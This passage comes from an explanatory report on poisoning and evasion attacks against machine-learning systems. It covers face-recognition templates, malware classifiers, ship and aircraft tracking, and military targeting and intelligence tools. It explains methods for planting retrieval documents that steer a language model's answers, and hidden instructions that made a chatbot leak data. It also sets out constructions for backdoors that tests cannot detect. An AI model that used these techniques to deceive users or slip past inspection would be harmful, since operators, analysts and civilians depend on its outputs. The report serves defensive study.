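| With the average of all pictures | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With the average, favouring recent pictures | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the closest picture | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| With the closest picture, favouring recent ones | 86% | 97% | 97% |

Favouring recent pictures helps the system follow an ageing face, but in these tests it also made the attack much faster. The table shows results for an attacker who knew the network. When he had to design the glasses on a different network, the success rate after ten attempts fell to around 15%, mostly because the system never accepted his first disguises. The glasses were only added digitally to photographs, so the experiment does not show how often printed ones would work.

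The proposed defence checks whether successive updates push the template in the same direction. It detected over 99% of attacks at the second poisoned picture, but at that setting it also rejected about 7% of legitimate updates, and up to 14% when the owner had started wearing glasses. Because the defence compares two updates, it can't catch the first poisoned picture. Detection at the second is early enough for a system that matches against the average of its stored pictures, but one that matches against the closest stored picture may already accept the attacker by then.

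A face recognition system at the entrance to a secure building might be open to poisoning by the people it scans if it updates employees' templates each time they walk in. A border watchlist made from photographs that the authority chose does not have this weakness.

### Malware and aircraft

Malware classifiers have to learn from new files, and some systems choose those files by how unusual they are. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a company that takes files from public threat-intelligence platforms. A drift detector ranks the files by how much they differ from earlier training data. Analysts examine the most unusual ones, usually 500, and the company retrains its classifier on them.

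An attacker can upload harmless programs with an added pattern, such as unused space or extra function calls. This is called clean-label poisoning because the analysts correctly label the programs harmless. If the retrained classifier learns that the pattern means "harmless", the attacker can add it to malware. The company is more likely to train on the attacker's harmless programs if they look unusual.

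The finished malware must also avoid looking unusual, or an analyst will examine it. Yang and colleagues found that changes that fool the classifier do not always fool the drift detector, so the combination can be harder to beat than the classifier alone. In one of the two collections they used, the attacker could alter only 17 of the 2,381 features the classifier examines without risking breaking the program. But the researchers also assumed that every new training file came from the attacker, which no real platform would allow.

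Aircraft-tracking detectors are exposed in a different way, because anyone can broadcast to them. Aircraft transmit their position, speed and identity by radio using a system called ADS-B. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) points out that the system has no security controls and that an attacker with an affordable radio can send false messages over long distances. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) describes a detector that uses records from FlightRadar24, a tracking network with thousands of ground stations, to learn what flights on a route normally look like.

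Both papers deal with false messages sent to a detector that has already been trained, which is evasion or simple deception rather than poisoning. If an operator regularly retrained the detector on incoming messages, an attacker could broadcast phantom flights that strayed a little further from the route each week, until the detector accepted a real detour as normal. This attack is so far only hypothetical. The attacker would have to outweigh the real flights on the same route, and radar would show that the phantom aircraft weren't there.

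### Stored examples

A neural network that trains only on the newest attacks loses the ability to detect older ones. When Ariffin and colleagues updated their intrusion detector this way, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They restored it to above 99.8% by keeping a store of old examples and mixing them into every update. An altered example in the store therefore affects every later update.

Flipping the labels of stored examples reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, which any operator would notice. A backdoor was much harder to notice because overall accuracy stayed above 97%. Its trigger was a particular timing between packets, which an attacker can control, and the attack succeeded on 95–100% of connections with the trigger. Reese and colleagues had given a hidden trigger in network traffic as an example of what a poisoned intrusion detector might allow, and this experiment shows that it can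 work, at least on one public benchmark from 2017.

Flipping a stored label requires write access to the store, which someone who only sends traffic doesn't have. The danger comes mainly from insiders and from intruders who have already broken in. *METANOIA* (2025) presents another intrusion detector that replays old data, and acknowledges that replay makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning.

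### How often to update

In the running-mean example, the size of each update limits both how fast the detector can follow honest change and how fast an attacker can move the mean. If honest values grow by $g$ per update, the mean lags behind them by $g/0.05$. The detector raises false alarms once that lag exceeds 20, so it can follow growth of up to 1 per update. The intruder moved the mean by 0.95 per update.

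| Share of the distance the mean moves | Fastest honest growth it can follow | Updates until the detector accepts 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 per update | 422 |
| 5% | 1 per update | 85 |
| 20% | 4 per update | 22 |

Making the updates five times smaller gives the company five times as long to notice the attack, but legitimate growth then sets off false alarms even when it is only a fifth as fast. Updating less often has the same effect. Examining the values more closely doesn't solve the problem, because the intruder's values can be identical to those of a growing business. Drift alarms aren't a reliable way to identify poison either. In one test in *Online AutoML* (2026), only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned example.

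The company needs information beyond the values it monitors, such as who sent the connections or whether the business has grown. How much it can slow the updates depends on what it is monitoring. Employees' faces change over years, so the operators of a secure building can turn off automatic updates and occasionally rephotograph staff after checking their identity. A malware classifier updated that rarely would miss most of the malware it is meant to detect.

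## False inputs to intelligence and targeting systems

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data can still feed false material to the finished model, a technique called evasion. One false image or document can matter a great deal in military intelligence, where a single program may combine many sources and the officer reading the result may see only a few of them.

### How a targeting system combines its data

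A decision support system ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person formally decides. One example is the American military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in the 2026 war, Maven gathered and combined information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

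*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, in more detail. It takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' position signals and social media posts. Image models look for vehicles and buildings, and language models search the text for hostile groups, places and intentions. Users can ask questions in plain English and set rules that trigger automatic notifications. Much of this comes from Palantir's description, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it.

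Armies control their own sensors but not the commercial and public data they combine with their sensor data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that armies combine the two because AI systems generally work better with more data, and warns that doing so carries risks.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe an imagined targeting decision. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the system matches aircraft with munitions and estimates the harm to civilians. When the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already nearby. A false record could do damage at each of these steps. The records in the table are invented.

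| Step | False record | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets | Faked posts about army trucks at a warehouse | The warehouse moves up the list |
| Estimating civilian harm | A database entry that leaves out a school | The estimate is too low |
| Choosing a strike | A false position for the target | The system recommends the wrong place |

Some arithmetic shows how much one record can weigh. Suppose that one ship in a hundred in some stretch of sea carries weapons parts, and that a program treats each incriminating report as ten times likelier if the ship carries them than if it doesn't. For $n$ independent reports, the odds are

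$$\frac{P(\text{weapons parts})}{P(\text{no weapons parts})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 10^{\,n}$$

Two reports give a probability of about 50%, and a third raises it to 91%, even if an attacker forged it. The error can be larger if the program counts copies of one false claim as separate reports. If a news site and a social media account both repeat the claim, for example, the probability for a ship with one genuine report against it rises from 9% to 91%. Real systems weigh evidence in more complicated ways, but any system that adds up reports needs a way to identify those that share an origin.

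Records can be wrong without an attacker. During the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, and critics of the campaign blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. They said officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and analysts had either missed public information about the school, which stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, or not entered it in the targeting database. Semafor adds that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. That may be true of a program that examines the images afresh, but one that relies on the database would repeat the omission.

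### Altered appearance

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, gave an early demonstration of evasion against person detectors. They designed a printed picture, about 40 cm square, that made a popular detector called YOLOv2 overlook a person who held it in front of their body. They found the picture by a search much like training, except that the detector's parameters $\theta$ stayed fixed and the pixels of the patch $p$ changed:

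$$\hat{p} = \underset{p}{\arg\min}\ \Big[\text{average of } s_\theta(x \oplus p)\Big] + \alpha\, C_{\text{print}}(p) + \beta\, C_{\text{smooth}}(p)$$

Here $x \oplus p$ is a photograph of people with the patch pasted onto them, and $s_\theta$ is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. The term $C_{\text{print}}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and $C_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. With the best patch, the detector found only about a quarter of the people in the test photographs.

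The patch's designers needed a copy of the detector but not access to its training data, which the T-shirt backdoor in *Dangerous Cloak* requires. The patch had to sit near the middle of the body, and it did not work well on detectors of a very different design.

An enemy could likewise repaint its vehicles to confuse a target-recognition system, though a radar that doesn't register paint may still find them.

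### False positions and sensor readings

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). Like the aircraft messages that intrusion detectors learn from, these broadcasts carry no proof that they are true. A crew can send a false position or switch the transmitter off. An outsider who interferes with satellite navigation can cause an honest crew to broadcast a false position without knowing it.

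SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) examines the tanker *Skipper*, which the US Coast Guard boarded on 10 December 2025. American authorities said that the ship had falsely claimed to be registered in Guyana, and that it had earlier been sanctioned as part of a network financing Hezbollah and a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. SkyTruth reviewed the ship's track from the start of 2025 and confirmed three episodes in which it broadcast false positions. This is good evidence that ships falsify their positions in practice, but weaker evidence of attacks on AI, because a tanker hiding from sanctions inspectors has reason to send the same signals whether a person or a program reads them.

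A speed check catches crude falsification of ship positions. A tanker that reports two positions 300 nautical miles apart within two hours would need to travel at 150 knots, roughly ten times its normal speed. But if the false track drifts away from the true one by ten nautical miles an hour, the reported speeds can stay plausible while the error grows to 240 nautical miles in a day. Detecting that error requires an independent source, such as a satellite image of the ship's reported position.

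The Australian Naval Institute describes Theia, a program from the company SynMax that uses satellite data to look for suspicious ship movements. It flags ships that change their identity or destination, or that switch off AIS at particular times or places. Such a program can treat a missing signal as information, though a signal can also be missing because the transmitter is broken.

Analysts in other countries also use public position data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese firm claimed to have located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials and former intelligence analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate American stealth communications, but were concerned about the rise of such companies. The United States could try to mislead such a firm with false broadcasts of its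 own. But civilian ships receive the same broadcasts, and Homeland Security Newswire warns that an attack meant only to fool a targeting system can cause economic losses and harm civilians.

### Documents planted for a language model

Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Maven reportedly includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. A language model's parameters contain nothing about events after its training, so developers often connect it to a search program. The program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

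Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted document has to meet. The search program must select it, and it must then steer the model to the attacker's answer:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{selected}) \times P(\text{steers the answer} \mid \text{selected})$$

If a document has an 80% chance of being selected and steers the answer half the time when it is, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. The attack fails if no search finds the document, however persuasive it is.

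The search program turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, much like face templates, and selects the $k$ passages most similar to the question. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts. When the attacker cannot see inside the search program, the first part repeats the question to make the text similar to it. The second part is a short passage, written by another language model, that supports the false answer. For the question "What is the *Meridian* carrying?", about an invented ship, the planted text would repeat the question and then describe a port inspection that found centrifuge parts.

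They tested this on three public collections of questions, planting five texts for each question and using a search program that returned five passages. The table gives the results for Google's PaLM 2 model.

| Question set | Texts in the database | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% |

Five texts among 2.7 million are about 0.0002% of the database. That share is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty, because the planted texts compete only with passages about the same question. They usually took nearly all of the five places in the search results, so the model received hardly any genuine passages. The attack worked less often when the search program returned many more passages than the attacker had planted.

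Despite the paper's name, the attack does not change the model's parameters. It also assumes that the attacker knows the question and can add texts to the database. Knowing the exact question is a strong assumption for an intelligence system, although an enemy could guess that somebody will ask what a particular ship is carrying. Anyone can publish a web page, but a store of classified intercepts is much harder to reach. An enemy who knows that somebody is listening could still get false information into that store by saying it on the radio.

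*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of planted texts needed to one per question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and found that they worked well on the standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them. It also found that more elaborate systems, including AI agents that use retrieval, remained vulnerable, and that the defences it tested did not protect them reliably. The laboratory success rates above 90% therefore probably overstate the danger for a subject that many genuine documents cover, but they may be more accurate for an obscure ship that almost nobody has written about.

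A planted document can also contain instructions instead of false facts. The trade website ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which researchers used a hidden instruction to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. An intelligence agency that lets a model read outside documents and classified files in the same session would risk a leak as well as a wrong answer.

### The Pravda network

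The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is the largest known attempt to put propaganda where chatbots might find it. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translated into many languages. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes this as a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation. It also mentions follow-up research by the Atlantic Council, which found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites.

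NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from somebody who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48%, and gave no answer in the rest. Only 56 responses, or 12%, contained a link to a Pravda article.

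Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found a much lower figure when they tested four chatbots with 13 questions. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The researchers argue that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable outlets have published little on a subject, because a search then finds few other pages. On this view, Russia has not trained the chatbots to prefer its version, and the remedy is better sources on neglected subjects.

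The two audits' figures differ far more for repetition than for citation. Much of the gap may come from the questions, since two of NewsGuard's three phrasings pushed the chatbot towards the false claim. Those phrasings are a reasonable test of misuse, but they overstate how often someone asking a neutral question would see the claim repeated. Alyukov and colleagues' sample was small. AI companies have since replaced the models in both audits, so neither figure is a current rate.

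The fact that a chatbot repeats a claim also doesn't show how the claim reached it. If the answer links to a Pravda page, the chatbot probably found it by searching. If there is no link, the model may have learned the claim in training, perhaps from another site, or may have repeated the premise of a leading question. Even the lower estimate should worry an agency that monitors small incidents in languages with few news outlets, because the network may face little competition on those subjects.

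### The report about a Chinese ship

An AI-assisted intelligence report can be dangerously wrong even when nobody has planted false information. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that such a report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

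Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which one source called "entirely false", and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

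These sources blame the chatbot's misidentification, which makes the case an error rather than evasion or poisoning. Other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN and so do not independently confirm it. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. Some details changed in the retelling. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the supposed components were going to Iran, while AFP notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

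The accounts also differ on who combined the source material. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it the combined material. If the chatbot searched public sources itself, an enemy could have planted a document for it to find when answering the analyst's question. If the analyst chose the material, the enemy would first have had to get the document past the analyst. In either case, the second use of AI made the claim look like an ordinary intelligence report, so a reader could not tell from the format that a chatbot had supplied the central fact.

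### Withdrawing an input and repairing a model

Removing a false input usually ends the attack, but some of its effects may remain. The table compares three kinds of false input with poisoned training data.

| What is false | How long it works | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed patch | While the camera sees it | Take it away or use another sensor | The weakness that the patch exploited |
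| A position report | Until an operator rejects it | Correct the ship's track | Reports based on the old track |
| A planted document | While search can find it | Delete it or block its source | Copies, and answers already sent out |
| Poisoned training data | While anyone uses the model | Repair or retrain the model | Older copies of the model |

Finding a false document may take much longer than deleting it. An investigator needs a log of which passages the search program gave the model for each answer, and which reports later used that answer. Without this log, the agency can delete the document and still have its claim in a dozen finished reports. The next search may then retrieve one of those reports as an apparently independent source, which is the double counting that raised the estimate for the ship from 9% to 91% in the arithmetic example.

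A false input can also continue to affect a system after its source is blocked if the operator keeps the input and later trains a model on it. A company that runs a chatbot can quickly block every known Pravda site from its search results, but this does not remove any claims the model learned from those sites' articles during training.

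## Why a poisoned model passes inspection and testing

A supplier can carefully inspect its training data for poisoning, and a buyer can carefully test the finished model, without either finding anything wrong.

### Looking through the data

Suppose that an attacker has poisoned 100 of a supplier's million training images. Nobody can look at a million pictures, so an inspector checks 10,000 at random, which is 1% of them. Each poisoned image has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that she sees none of them is

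$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

She would have to check about 29,500 images to have a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned image. Her chances get worse if the dataset grows but the number of poisoned examples stays the same. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on the equivalent of about 155 million documents the length of their poisoned ones. A random check of 10,000 of these would miss all 250 poisoned documents more than 98% of the time.

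The inspector also has to recognise a poisoned image when she sees it. If she recognises one in five, each of the 100 images has only a 0.2% chance of revealing the attack, and she has an 82% chance of missing it.

A false label often looks like an honest mistake. If careless annotators got 1% of the labels wrong, her sample of 10,000 images contains about 100 honest errors and, on average, one poisoned image. If she finds a stop sign with a sticky note on it and the label "speed limit", she will probably correct the label without investigating further. She might notice the sticky notes if she saw several such signs, but a sample of this size has only about an 8% chance of containing three or more of the 100 poisoned images.

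Clean-label poisoning removes even the wrong label, so the altered images pass the inspector's main check, which is whether the label fits the picture.

### Tests without the trigger

A buyer's test measures how often the model is right on a set of examples. Let $f$ be an honestly trained model and $g$ a backdoored one, and suppose that they give the same answer to every input without the trigger. For any test set $T$ in which the trigger never appears,

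$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y] \;=\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbf{1}[g(x)=y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so both sides are accuracies. The two accuracies are equal because every term is equal. A larger or harder test set doesn't change this, and neither does any other performance measure calculated from the models' answers.

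Real backdoored models differ a little from clean ones, but the difference can be too small to distinguish from chance. In the invented border example, the gap was 0.1 points on 10,000 ordinary pairs, which is about how much a score would typically vary with the random choice of test pairs.

Random spot checks miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. If one traveller in 100,000 wears the green glasses that act as the trigger, a test on 10,000 travellers has about a 10% chance of including one. Even then, that traveller would add only one error to the roughly 100 that a network with 99% accuracy makes anyway.

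### Searching for the trigger

A tester cannot find the trigger by feeding the model every possible input, because there are too many. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) calculates the number for several well-known datasets. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it is $256^{150528}$, which has more than 362,000 digits.

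Restricting the search to small patches doesn't make it feasible. A colour patch of three by three pixels consists of 27 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{65}$ patches, not counting the different positions each could take in an image. Testing a billion patches a second would take about $10^{56}$ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds.

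A backdoor often responds to patterns that only resemble the trigger, so a tester doesn't have to find the exact one. A tester who has the model's parameters can start with a random patch, calculate which small change would push the model furthest towards a wrong answer, make it, and repeat. Researchers call this trigger inversion, and Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful approach in IARPA's TrojAI programme. But the tester has to guess what kind of trigger to look for, and a search for small patches can miss a style of makeup or a colour filter over the whole picture. In language models, a trigger can even be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for these models.

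### Faults that nobody planted

Sometimes a poisoned model does show symptoms, but they have innocent explanations too.

| What the operator notices | Possible attack | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls a little every month | Gradual poisoning of new training data | Data drift |
| Some training labels are wrong | Label flipping | Careless annotators |
| The model errs whenever a certain object is in view | A backdoor | A shortcut learned by accident |

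Suppose that drift noticeably lowers a camera system's accuracy in one month out of ten, and poisoning in one month out of a thousand. An operator who blames drift for every drop will be right about 99% of the time. But when the cause is poisoning, retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, may add more poisoned data. The operator can't identify poisoning by how suddenly accuracy drops, because replacing a port's cameras overnight can also cause a sudden drop.

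Shortcuts can be even harder to tell from an attack. A shortcut is a misleading pattern that a model learns from honest data, for example that cows stand on grass. Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural trojans", though in part of their report they prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended the fault.

Testers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for natural trojans among the mistakes that backdoor detectors made. In each round of the programme, research teams sorted a set of models into clean and backdoored. The testers then picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams had labelled as backdoored. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4–14% of the clean models, or 121 out of 1,490 in total. The other three rounds had only one or two each.

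To find what the misjudged models had in common, the testers compared those models' settings with the settings of 10,000 randomly drawn groups of clean models. The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, in which developers deliberately distort training examples to make a model more robust. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same one of eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. But the pattern changed from round to round, and the teams correctly judged many models with the same settings. Some of the misjudged models may have had no exploitable weakness and simply differed from the models the teams had used to develop their detectors.

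In a second experiment, the testers searched directly for patches that would make clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. Large patches worked well on both kinds of model. On some backdoored models, the search for small patches recovered the planted trigger. The other small patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, and Reese and colleagues report none with a success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers almost always worked. They conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural weaknesses don't seem to have distorted the programme's scores.

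Their report's opening summary goes further and describes natural trojans as blurring the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one. The patch experiment gives that claim only limited support. It also used a round in which the teams had misjudged just one of 108 clean models, so it can't show whether the models that often fooled detectors had stronger weaknesses.

An intelligence agency could face the same problem with satellite images. If most schools in the training pictures have a football pitch and most military bases don't, a classifier may learn that a pitch means a school. Reese and colleagues suggest that an army could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it. This would be evasion, since nobody tampered with the training data, but to an investigator it could look like a backdoor triggered by the pitch.

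To search for such shortcuts systematically, they trained a classifier on a public collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories. It was right 67% of the time. They then compared its error rates under different conditions:

$$z = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ is the error rate on $n$ images taken under some condition, $p'$ is the error rate on the $n'$ other images of the same category, and $\bar p$ is the error rate on all of them together. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate on the rest by 14.3 standard errors. This was the most extreme result from up to 288 windows of time. Choosing the most extreme result inflates the score, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce one this large. The score measures how certain the difference is,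 not how big. The difference may also be due to something that varies with time of day, such as the region that a satellite was passing over.

### What a buyer cannot compare

Buyers often have neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model, and many bought a finished model to avoid the cost of training one. The data would at least let them look for suspicious examples, and a clean copy would let them run both models on the same inputs and investigate every difference in output. A difference alone would not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor, because even without poisoning, two training runs that start from different random values produce models with different parameters and different outputs for some inputs.

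Pichler and colleagues examine how far additional evidence would help, and whether one method could detect every possible backdoor without assumptions about the attacker.

| What the inspector has | Could one method detect every backdoor? |
|---|---|
| The model and some clean examples | No |
| The training data and some clean examples | No |
| The training data and exact knowledge of what clean data look like | Only if there are very few possible inputs |
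| All of this and exact knowledge of what the poisoned data look like | Yes, if clean and poisoned data differ enough |

For the third row, they prove that the number of training examples $N$ must be at least about

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible inputs, $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate and $\beta$ is how much clean and poisoned data may overlap. For ImageNet, with an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.1%, the inspector would need more than $10^{181252}$ training examples.

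The proof concerns the worst case. It shows that some combination of honest data and attack will defeat any method the inspector uses. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that checks a cloud of data points from one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction moves half of the 150 points and reverses their labels so that the cloud looks the same from that direction. The detector raises no alarm, although the classifier trained on these points has learned a different rule.

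They accept that detection methods work against particular kinds of backdoor, but each method has to assume something about the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. They also criticise nearly all studies of defences for testing only backdoored models and not reporting how often a method wrongly flags a clean one. The misjudged models in TrojAI show why a buyer needs that figure.

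### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can go beyond exploiting gaps in a buyer's tests and plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. They gave two kinds of construction, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of buyer.

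One method works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a photograph, the signature could be hidden in tiny changes to the pixels. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the model's output with the answer the trainer chose. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. However, a buyer who can examine the model's parameters might notice the extra component.

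The other construction fools even a buyer who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$ from the data. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then turns every cosine by half a circle:

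$$\cos\big(2\pi(u+\tfrac12)\big) = -\cos(2\pi u)$$

All the terms change sign, so the answer does too. The doctored $g_i$ look random, and distinguishing them from honest ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems.

This backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract them to get $k$ and use it on any other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider who doesn't know $k$ can efficiently find changes that fool the network at least as well as $k$ does, so even if $k$ stays secret, it gives the trainer no advantage.

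Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to some deep networks and gave the trainer a real advantage. Their backdoor makes the network produce nearly the same output for two different inputs. In face recognition, dissimilar pictures could get similar templates, though they tried it only on small pictures of clothing. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guess whether a model has the backdoor. The method requires that the first layer consist of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much. Many networks don't meet these conditions.

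### Why the proofs do not cover ordinary poisoning

In both of these constructions with doctored random numbers, the training data can be untampered, but the attacker has to control the training or at least the source of the random numbers. A dishonest contractor who trains a model for an agency has that control, but a stranger who posts photographs online doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors from data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable. Existing defences find some of these backdoors because the poisoned examples form a distinct group in the network's features.

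*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves part of this expectation. When an attacker plants a secret rule through labels, the model has to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can run the same training and learn it too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

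The paper tests this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One backdoor responded when the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggered lists, the attacker's models distinguished new triggered lists from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. Another backdoor combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, in a way that resembles a cryptographic problem. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new lists, and neither did the defender's.

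The proof leaves much of the buyer's problem unsolved. It does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has tailored to a secret key. It also concerns reconstructing a rule from examples of the trigger, which a buyer who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor usually doesn't have. In one experiment, trigger inversion supplied good enough examples when the trigger had up to eight phrases, but it mostly failed with ten.

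### Defence without finding the backdoor

An agency could instead check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker changes a model's answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, including one called the trigger. The defender receives a model and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The defender can train several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and have them vote on the input. Small samples rarely include any changed answers, so the new models usually give the original answer. If their vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender flags the input as the trigger.

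With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

$$1 - c\,d\,\varepsilon$$

where $c$ is a constant and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible this type of model is. A very flexible model is therefore safe only if the backdoor affects extremely few inputs. With realistic computing, the defender can still win for types of model that are easy to learn from examples, but under cryptographic assumptions no efficient strategy works for every type. The game also picks the trigger at random. If attackers could choose it themselves, as a real one would choose the green glasses, the defender could not win.

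Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove some backdoors without finding them, and compare this to washing one's hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Suppose that the right answer $r(x)$ is a simple linear function of the input. Then for any random $u$,

$$r(x) = r(x+u) - r(u)$$

The defender queries the model on $x+u$ and $u$, where $u$ is random, instead of on the suspicious input $x$, and subtracts the second output from the first. Neither $x+u$ nor $u$ is likely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender can reduce this error rate by repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the median. The full method also ensures that the substitute inputs look like ordinary data.

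The defence needs no access to the model's parameters and works even against the undetectable backdoors of 2022. But it works only if the right answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows of such a pattern linking the pixels of a photograph to the identity of the person in it.

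## Securing the data and limiting the effect of poison

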